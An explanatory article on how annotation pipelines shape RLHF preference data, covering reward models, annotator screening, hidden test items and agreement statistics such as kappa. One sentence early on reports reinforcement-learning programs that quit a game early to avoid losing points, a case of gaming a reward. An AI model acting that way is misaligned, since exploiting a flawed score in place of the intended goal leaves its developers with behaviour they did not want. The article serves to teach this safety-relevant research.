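# How annotation pipeline design shapes the quality of preference data

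## Preference data and how it is collected

Preference data are records of human judgements about which of two responses from an AI system is better. Developers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tone or knowing what to leave out. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

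Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior. Someone has to write that formula, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes cases where this went badly, such as programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments instead. Someone who couldn't write a formula for a good condolence letter can still read two letters and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its scores as the reward.

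Developers do not need human preferences for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, because they can train against the check directly. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which introduces a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that human feedback remains important for everything else, such as judging whether a story is engaging. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models.

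### What a comparison records

Each item of preference data is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Annotators range from anonymous crowdworkers to specialists with a degree in the subject. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert presents two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks the audience which is better.

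A preference label is relative. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response only has to be better than the one it is compared with. The comparison is still usable even if both responses are wrong.

Many projects record more than which response an annotator prefers. Wang and colleagues gave annotators six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, plus a way to reject both, and asked them to justify their choice in a sentence or two. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two responses before training, so they often use the extra detail for filtering and quality checks.

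Other projects collect rankings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but reflects far fewer than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together gave better results. A dataset's advertised number of comparisons can therefore be much larger than the number of judgements behind it.

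### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that outputs this number. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins:

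P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Lambert notes that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the probability.

Training adjusts the model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison there is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

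loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores together nearly three times as strongly. The loss is the same whether the annotator misclicked or had a good reason to choose B, so the reward model learns from label errors as well as correct labels.

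The difference between two scores is in effect an estimate of how unevenly annotators would split between the two responses. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 73 chose A, the total loss would be lowest at a score difference of about 1.

A trained reward model can score far more responses than any team of annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of using one. In best-of-N, the simpler method, a language model writes N summaries and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring summaries more often. A penalty keeps the changed model close to the original, partly because the reward model was trained only on summaries of a certain kind and its scores may be unreliable for very different ones.

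The method spread because of its results. In that 2020 experiment, people preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human examples. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found the same pattern for general instructions, with annotators preferring their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers still use this method. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes training reward models to predict which of two responses people find more engaging, with three annotators judging each pair.

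### The stages of collection

A developer can hire annotators directly, but many buy the work from a vendor. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with more of the data discarded from the early batches. Collecting data in batches is sensible with or without a vendor. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed the advice on building text datasets and recommend a cycle in which annotators label a slice of the data, managers evaluate it, and problems are fixed before labeling continues.

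1. Instructions: the developer writes down what "better" means and tries the wording out in a small pilot, so that annotators do not each apply a private standard.
2. Selection: candidates take a qualification test, which they must pass before doing paid production work, and this keeps out people who cannot do the task.
3. Training: new annotators practise on comparisons that the developer has already judged, so that their early labels do not follow a different standard from their later ones.
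4. Checking: managers mix in hidden test items, comparisons with a known answer that look like any other, to stop carelessness from going unnoticed.
5. Feedback: reviewers send back poor work with an explanation, so that the same mistake does not return in the next batch.
6. Redundancy: several annotators label the same comparison independently, so that one person's slip does not decide it.
7. Aggregation: a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns several labels into one, which keeps contradictory labels for the same comparison out of the training data.
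8. Adjudication: a further judgement or a discussion settles a disagreement, so that a mechanical rule does not have the last word on hard cases.
9. Final inspection: the developer examines a sample of the finished data and estimates its error rate, to avoid training on a faulty delivery.

Few projects follow all of these practices, and some skip steps on purpose. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to spend the same effort on more comparisons. Klie and colleagues call these good practices because respected textbooks recommend them or because many projects use them, but they note that only a few studies have thoroughly investigated how each one affects quality.

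### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, propose treating label collection as a form of measurement and borrow two terms from the social sciences, reliability and validity. A label is reliable if other annotators, or the same annotator a week later, would give the same one. It is valid if it captures what the developer wanted to know. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

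In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If everyone on a team took it to mean informative, their labels would agree closely, but a developer who wanted a supportive chatbot would get reliable labels for the wrong quality. Having the same team label the data again would not reveal the problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related problem in their own data: the annotators had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what the user wanted.

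Annotation errors can be random or systematic. Random errors favor one response or the other by chance, as when an annotator misclicks or chooses arbitrarily between two nearly identical responses. Systematic errors favor the same kinds of response across annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar examples, in which annotators tend to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Lambert adds a tendency to prefer responses that flatter or agree with the user.

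A hypothetical example shows why the difference between random error and shared bias matters. Suppose that 90% of careful readers would prefer response A to response B. If annotators report their own preference backwards one time in ten, at random, A still receives 82% of the labels, and the majority vote of a handful of annotators will usually favor A. Now suppose instead that B is longer, and that six annotators in ten choose the longer response while the other four judge carefully. A then receives only 36% of the labels, and adding annotators makes the wrong result look more certain.

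It is unclear how much of the error in real preference data is systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency in two human feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, was skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancel out would be unlikely to cause shifts that large. But these were ratings, many of them on contested questions of value, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task. They think it plausible that disagreement is mostly random when one response is clearly better.

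### Why agreement stands in for accuracy

*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true label. For many other kinds of data, someone can determine the right answer, as a botanist can identify the plant in a photograph. But when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it wordy, neither is mistaken.

Developers can measure annotators' accuracy by treating a trusted person's judgement as the correct answer. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they considered good, and counted how often annotators made the same choice as a researcher. On one subset, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, although researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Hidden test items work the same way, since the "known" answer to a comparison is usually an earlier judgement by someone the developer trusts. When no trusted judgement is available,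 developers compare annotators with each other and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Harvey and colleagues warn that agreement on preference tasks is not necessarily meaningful, because two people with different tastes can both be right.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. It depends heavily on the material, so a developer could raise it just by sending out easier pairs. In the 2020 summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

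Two people who choose blindly will also agree on half of all comparisons. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two annotators each pick the first response half the time, by chance they would both pick the first on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comparisons and both pick the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 72% of comparisons, a typical figure for this kind of work, their kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. This counts as "moderate" on one well-known scale, though Klie and colleagues consider all such cut-offs arbitrary.

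The correction for chance agreement matters when annotators share a habit. If both picked the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 72% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.13. Without such a habit, kappa for a two-way choice is twice the agreement rate minus one, so the two figures carry the same information.

If each comparison has a right answer and two equally accurate annotators make mistakes independently, 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. Both are then right on 69% of comparisons and both wrong on 3%. If they share a bias, they are wrong together more often, and their accuracy could be much lower at the same 72% agreement. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether their mistakes are independent.

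Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded judgements, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The common version squares the distance between scores, so on a scale from 0 to 4, scores of 0 and 1 count as a disagreement of 1, while scores of 0 and 4 count as 16. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored responses on such a scale, weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the vendor's reviewers checked the annotations.

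Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for the newer dataset, but they calculated it after filtering the labels. Three to five annotators labelled each comparison. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded the comparison if even those three were too far apart. This filtering raises agreement regardless of annotator quality, just as at least three of any five coin tosses always match. The effect is weaker on a six-option scale, and the researchers also credit strict recruitment and quality control, but a kappa calculated after filtering is not comparable with one calculated from raw labels.

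## Selecting and testing annotators

Developers choose annotators in four main ways. They can ask for credentials, such as a degree or work experience, or set a qualification test made of sample comparisons. They can also train candidates and then hire those who pass a final test, or judge candidates by other work, such as how well they write. A project can combine these methods, and each has its own costs and overlooks different things.

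| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Higher pay and fewer candidates | Careless work, or a private idea of what "better" means |
| Sample comparisons | Researchers have to judge the test items first | Errors that the researchers share, and lucky passes on a short test |
| Training with a pass mark | Time spent on people who then fail | Care that lasts only until the test is over |
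| Other work | Little, since someone only has to read it | Poor judgement or no fact-checking in people who write well |

### Credentials

Credentials matter most when a layperson could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who has never programmed can see that an explanation of code reads well but cannot tell that the code will crash. For the HelpSteer3 dataset (2025), Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and engineering comparisons, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual comparisons. General comparisons had no extra requirement. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

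The agreement figures do not show whether these requirements helped. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for the general comparisons, so annotators who faced no special requirement agreed just as closely. But like the dataset's overall kappa, these figures come from filtered labels, and each group judged different material. Closer agreement would also be weak evidence of better labels, since non-programmers might all choose the program with tidier comments even if its code were worse.

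A fairer test gives experts and non-experts the same comparisons. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 209 comparisons on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, using responses from the Chinese language model Baichuan2-13B. The experts were highly educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of training. The non-experts came from the general public. Both groups marked the first response in each comparison as better than, the same as or worse than the second.

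The experts and the public gave the same verdict on 70% of the comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine of them. Most of their disagreements were in the remaining quarter, where one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not. When Yan and colleagues counted only better-or-worse verdicts, consistency rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%.

These figures do not show which group was right. Yan and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge 85 comparisons, mostly ones on which the two groups had disagreed. It matched the experts on 64% and the public on 44%. This is only weak evidence for the experts, because GPT-4 also makes mistakes and might share their tastes. The experts also had both more education and more training, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

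The public dataset MultiPref could be used to compare experts with crowdworkers on a much larger scale. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has four labels, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own experiments drew one of the four labels at random for training and used the majority vote as the correct answer in testing, so they treated both groups' labels equally and did not compare them.

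Collecting two labels from each group for each item could help a researcher tell whether experts are simply more accurate or the groups hold different standards. If experts were simply more accurate and everyone's errors were independent, two experts would agree most often, two crowdworkers least often, and an expert and a crowdworker in between. If the groups held different standards, the mixed pairs could agree least often.

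### Testing on sample comparisons

For InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the annotation vendor Scale AI, and chose them largely by testing. Candidates did four things:

- They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several responses to real users' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
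- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for tact, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and a writing score of 6. They treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to make the final choice from anonymized results.

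They also hired people from the same vendors without testing them, to find out whether the finished model would please annotators who had produced none of its training data. These unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. The gap is well outside the margins of error, which are about 1.5 points on each figure.

On this evidence, screening did not make annotators more consistent with each other, but it may still have met the researchers' stated aim of finding people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful responses. Only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data contained sensitive content, so even a large improvement in spotting harmful responses would barely change the overall agreement rate. Unscreened annotators could also agree more because they share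 a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. The comparison between the two groups was also not a randomized experiment.

### How long the test should be

A short test lets many weak candidates through by luck. Suppose that a developer sets 20 comparisons and hires anyone who matches the researchers' answer on at least 15. Call the share of answers that a candidate would match over thousands of comparisons their true agreement rate. The chance of passing is:

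P(pass) = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of items, m the pass mark, p the true agreement rate, and C(n, k) the number of ways to pick k items out of n. A candidate with a true agreement rate of 80% passes about 80% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% passes about 25% of the time. Someone who guesses blindly passes 2% of the time, so 20 items are enough to keep out nearly everyone who is not trying.

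Keeping the pass mark at 75% and lengthening the test separates the two candidates better:

| Items | Pass mark | Chance of passing at 80% true agreement | Chance of passing at 65% true agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 25% |
| 40 | 30 | 84% | 12% |
| 100 | 75 | 91% | 2% |

The quality of the team also depends on who applies. If half the candidates are at 80% and half at 65%, nearly a quarter of those who pass the 20-item test come from the 65% group. The average true agreement of everyone who passes is about 76.5%, only four points better than hiring at random. With 100 items, the gain is about seven points. If only one candidate in five is at 80%, more weak annotators than strong ones pass the 20-item test.

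Longer tests do little to sort candidates close to the pass mark. A candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% passes the 20-item test 62% of the time and the 100-item test 55% of the time. Retakes also undo some of the benefit. Given two independent attempts at the 20-item test, a candidate with a true rate of 65% passes at least once 43% of the time.

Longer tests also cost more. At five minutes per comparison, 100 items take each candidate more than eight hours. A developer with plenty of applicants could raise the pass mark instead. Requiring 17 out of 20 cuts the weaker candidate's chance of passing to 4%, but it also turns away nearly 60% of the candidates at 80%. A developer could also use a short test to remove the guessers and keep testing during production, when it is getting usable labels for its money.

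Researchers themselves may also fall short of a 75% pass mark. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Someone who agreed with the answer key at that rate would fail the 15-out-of-20 test nearly half the time. Developers can avoid this by using only test items on which several researchers already agree. The test then shows whether candidates can handle clear cases, but gives little information about how they handle close ones.

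### Training before the test

Training might raise a candidate from 65% to 80%, whereas a test can only sort candidates. The first dataset in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series relied on training (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). Candidates first completed preliminary assignments, including a check of their English. Those who qualified took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. About 200 annotators in the United States worked on the project.

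As in HelpSteer2, the annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 instead of choosing the better of two, with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings probably require more training than comparisons, because two people can agree that one response is wordier than another but disagree on whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. The researchers wrote guidelines that defined every level of every scale.

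Everyone took the course as part of the entry process, so the project had no untrained group for comparison, and its data cannot show how much the course improved the ratings. A developer could find out by giving candidates the same kind of test before and after training, with different items, and seeing how far scores rise. That would also show whether the money was better spent on teaching or on testing more applicants.

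### Whether tests select people who think like the researchers

Qualification tests and training courses usually compare candidates' answers with the developer's own. One objection is that this rewards people for sharing the researchers' tastes. The selected annotators would then look accurate, but the reward model would learn the preferences of a narrow group.

InstructGPT provides some evidence against a strong version of this objection. The screened annotators agreed with each other less than unscreened annotators did, but they should have agreed more if screening had picked people with one set of tastes. They also do not seem to have had the same backgrounds as the researchers. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, although roughly nine in ten had a degree.

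Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned the tastes of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the team. But the annotators in these groups had all passed the same screening, so the test could not detect a taste that the screening selected for.

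The unscreened annotators are better evidence on that point, and they preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened ones did. This evidence is still limited, because both groups came from the same vendors and the improvement over GPT-3 was so large that people with quite different tastes could have agreed on it. The researchers describe the model as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

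Annotators who agree with researchers may share their taste, but they may also agree because they understand the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. An annotator who agreed with the researchers in both cases would be following the instructions, whatever their own taste.

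The objection is strongest when the test includes matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better. A developer can address much of it by testing annotators only on comparisons that the written instructions settle, such as when one response breaks an explicit length limit. Whose preferences should count on the remaining comparisons is a separate decision, and it is better not to make it by accident through a qualification test.

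### Screening on agreement with other annotators

Developers can also select annotators without researchers' answers by keeping the candidates who agree most with each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, although their task had correct answers. Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a human judge who had not read the story decided which was right. The researchers recruited 30 judges, trained and tested them, and kept 21 based on how much they agreed with each other and the quality of their written explanations. They did not use the correct answers to select judges because they were studying how to supervise AI when nobody has an answer key.

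Whether this works depends on what kind of errors people make. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that everyone errs independently. A candidate who is right with probability p will agree with a colleague who is right with probability q at this rate:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a candidate who is also right 80% of the time agrees with them on 68% of questions, and a candidate who is right 65% of the time agrees on 59%. Mutual agreement therefore ranks the two candidates correctly, as long as colleagues are right more than half the time. But a 15-point gap in accuracy becomes a 9-point gap in agreement, so the developer needs more test items to detect the difference. The same applies to a test that uses one fallible researcher's answers as the answer key.

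A bias shared by most candidates can reverse the ranking. If most of them choose the longer response regardless of quality, a careful candidate will often be in the minority and may lose their place as a result. Reading candidates' explanations, as Khan and colleagues did, offers some protection because a reviewer can recognize a good reason for an unpopular choice.

The 21 judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, so the selection had not produced a group that agreed on wrong answers. How much the selection contributed to that accuracy is less clear, because the debates helped a great deal. People without help from the models were right only 60% of the time.

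### Judging annotators by their writing

Anthropic took the opposite approach to InstructGPT in the same year and did not screen annotators on their labels, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Annotators held conversations with an AI model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers began with experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way.

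The researchers' first main reason was a guess that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses, and writing was easier to check than labels. The second was that they wanted annotators to apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as useful for the effort involved as a smaller one with more checking, partly through the wisdom of the crowd.

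That hope is hard to reconcile with a dataset in which about 20 people did most of the work. Only the person having the conversation judged each comparison, so any averaging had to happen later, when the reward model learned from many similar comparisons.

The researchers later found that annotators agreed with them only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with similar projects. An annotator with that agreement rate would pass the 15-out-of-20 test about one time in five. The 63% figure is rough. The sample of about 320 comparisons alone gives a margin of error of about five points either way, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

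Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers let annotators define helpfulness for themselves. Some of it was probably random error, because the largest reward model, trained on these annotators' labels, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the annotators did. Wang and colleagues later classified the dataset's quality as poor, but they attributed the problems of such early datasets to the weak models that generated the responses as well as to limited quality control.

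Other errors were more systematic. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying is not helpful, yet annotators often preferred responses with broken web links. Anyone could have caught this by clicking the links, but a spot check of an annotator's writing does not show whether they will do that.

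## Checking annotators' work and giving them feedback

Annotators who worked carefully on an entry test can still get tired or careless later, so developers keep checking during production. They mix hidden test items into the normal work, add attention checks that anyone who reads them will pass, and ask for written reasons for some choices. They can also have many annotators label the same set of comparisons, called a shared calibration set, to see who often disagrees with the rest. Bad results may lead to a warning, more training or removal, and projects differ a lot in how soon they remove someone.

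### Hidden test items

Scale AI ran an early scheme of this kind for OpenAI, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Annotators had to pick the best of four short texts, such as summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers supplied written instructions and about 100 examples that they had judged themselves, and Scale handled the checking:

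1. A few trusted annotators learned the task from the instructions.
2. They judged a large number of items, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed.
3. Scale mixed these items into the work of its freelancers and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. How often a freelancer got a test item depended partly on how confident Scale already was in that person.
4. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on the test items.

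Scale also sometimes compared labels with a small number of answers from the researchers.

Checking annotators only with items on which trusted people agree is sensible, because a careful annotator should rarely fail them. But passing these items, like passing an entry test built from clear cases, gives little information about how someone handles close comparisons.

Test items can also become recognizable. Scale took its test items from the original language model, so at first they looked like the other texts. As training changed the model, its new texts looked less like the test items, and an observant freelancer could have learned to take care only when a text resembled the older ones. A developer can avoid this by making new test items for each batch.

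The checks added to the cost because OpenAI did not train on the answers to test items and threw away the work of poor annotators. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short project, finding good annotators could easily take more human effort than the labeling. They also found ratings harder to check than choices. In an earlier version, annotators scored texts from 1 to 10, and when most scores were 7 or 8, annotators could fool the filter with a simple strategy.

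Hidden test items are least likely to catch errors that the trusted annotators also make. The summarization models in this project ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the post. The researchers suggest that some annotators may have looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If the trusted annotators used the same shortcut, other annotators would have scored well on the test items by using it.

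### Attention checks and written reasons

Community Alignment is a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons that Meta researchers collected in five countries in 2025. Its instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinion, which was a problem for hidden test items because they need a right answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who describe the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, instead used attention tests that annotators could pass whatever their tastes or values. Annotators normally chose among four responses, but in an attention test only one of the four was related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise.

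Everyone began with ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase, and the project removed anyone who failed two. Each person got about one test on average, so the rule could only catch people who got more than one. Each group of 500 annotators from the same country and language also had to pass at least 85% of its tests before starting production. If careful annotators fail 5% of these tests and people who click at random fail 75%, a group could meet this standard with about one random clicker in seven. The group rule is probably more useful for finding a confusing interface or a bad translation than for finding careless individuals.

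The project relied more on written explanations to check annotators' work. During training, annotators explained every choice, and auditors rated the explanations in a sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could move on only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In production, annotators explained 28% of their choices. The project removed people who kept writing poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI to write them. Zhang and colleagues say they mainly tried to improve quality by giving extra guidance, but they also removed more than 350 people. For comparison, 3,603 annotators took part.

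Asking annotators to explain their choices can reveal misunderstandings that the labels alone don't show. If an annotator writes that response B is better because it is longer, a reviewer knows what to correct. But an annotator can choose carelessly and think of a reason afterwards, and someone has to read all the explanations. Community Alignment required explanations in English, even from annotators judging responses in Italian or Hindi, so that the vendor's managers could check them. This may have led some annotators to use translation or AI tools.

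### How many failures to allow

Suppose a developer gives each annotator five hidden test items, each with two possible answers, and removes anyone who fails two or more. If a careful annotator fails 5% of such items, the rule removes them about 2% of the time. Someone who clicks at random fails half the items on average, and the rule removes them about 81% of the time.

It is much less effective against annotators who are careless only some of the time. An annotator who clicks at random on half the items and judges the rest carefully would fail 27.5% of tests and would survive the rule more often than not.

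| Annotator | Five tests, removal at two failures | 20 tests, removal at two failures | 20 tests, removal at four failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Random half the time | 42% | 99% | 84% |
| Always random | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the middle column, failures add up over a long project while the limit stays the same, and after 20 tests the rule has removed a quarter of the careful annotators. A developer can prevent this by raising the limit as tests accumulate, or by counting only recent failures. More tests also take longer. If one item in ten is a test, an annotator has to work through 200 items to complete 20 tests, and the developer then has to decide whether to keep the labels that a removed annotator produced in the meantime.

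*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how annotators produced a dataset, describes a project that used almost the same rule as the example. Researchers asked people to judge how offensive tweets were. Each batch of 40 questions included five checks: one question that told annotators which answer to give, two repeated questions, and two tweets that the researchers considered clear cases. The researchers discarded every batch with two or more failures, which removed 12% of the data. If the failure rates in the example applied here, discarding 12% would mean that roughly one batch in eight came from someone clicking at random.

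Other projects have used stricter or looser rules for excluding annotators and answers, and *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) lists those of several older datasets. One team removed everyone whose accuracy on test items was below 70%, and another discarded answers that took less than half the median time. A third included only two control items and excluded anyone who failed either. That rule would remove nearly one in ten annotators who had a 5% chance of failing each item.

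### Expert checks and repeated comparisons

A developer who has no test items can ask an expert to judge some of an annotator's comparisons again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many this would take. They imagine an annotator who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The annotator agrees with the expert at this rate:

agreement = 1/2 + c × η / 2

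Here c is the kappa that a fully careful annotator would have with the expert. c is low when many comparisons are close or tastes differ. If c is 0.4, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons agrees 66% of the time. The expert would have to check about 1,500 comparisons to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

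The researchers also calculated the minimum number of checks needed per annotator if an ideal expert knew how the whole population would split on every comparison. Even then, three of the four datasets they examined needed between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. The fourth, which contained mostly clear-cut comparisons, needed far fewer. They point out that a company able to afford hundreds of expert checks per annotator every week could hire the experts to do the labeling instead.

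One proposal is to show annotators some comparisons twice and measure how often each annotator makes the same choice. Differences in taste between annotators don't matter because each person is compared only with themselves. If a careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, the predicted rate for an annotator who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons is 86%. About 110 repeats are then enough to tell the two apart.

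Showing annotators the same comparison twice only detects random error, since an annotator who always chooses the longer response would get a perfect consistency score. People may also remember their first answer, so the repeats need to be far apart. The method works best alongside test items that target known biases, such as a pair in which the longer response is clearly worse.

### Choosing test items and paying people to pass them

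In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden test items need near-certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest choosing comparisons where an existing reward model's scores are furthest apart, then having experts check them. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. They recommend using tens of test items, or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

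This takes little effort and finds easy comparisons, but if the reward model has learned to favor long responses, some of its most confident predictions may favor a response mainly because it is much longer. The test would then penalize annotators who correctly preferred the shorter one, so experts need to check the comparisons for such errors.

The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to choose the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine comparisons, two of which were tests. For half the participants, the tests looked like ordinary comparisons. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right.

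The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven comparisons, taking the existing labels in the dataset as correct:

| Type of test | Accuracy of people who passed both tests | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

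People who passed the tests were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who failed. The evidence that disguised tests work better than open ones is weak. The difference in accuracy between those who passed and those who failed was four points larger with disguised tests, but with 45 people in each group and seven scored comparisons per person, that figure has a standard error of at least five points, so it could easily be chance.

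The experiment also does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because it had no group without a bonus. To find out, a developer could offer the bonus to a random half of annotators and compare the two halves on items that do not affect pay.

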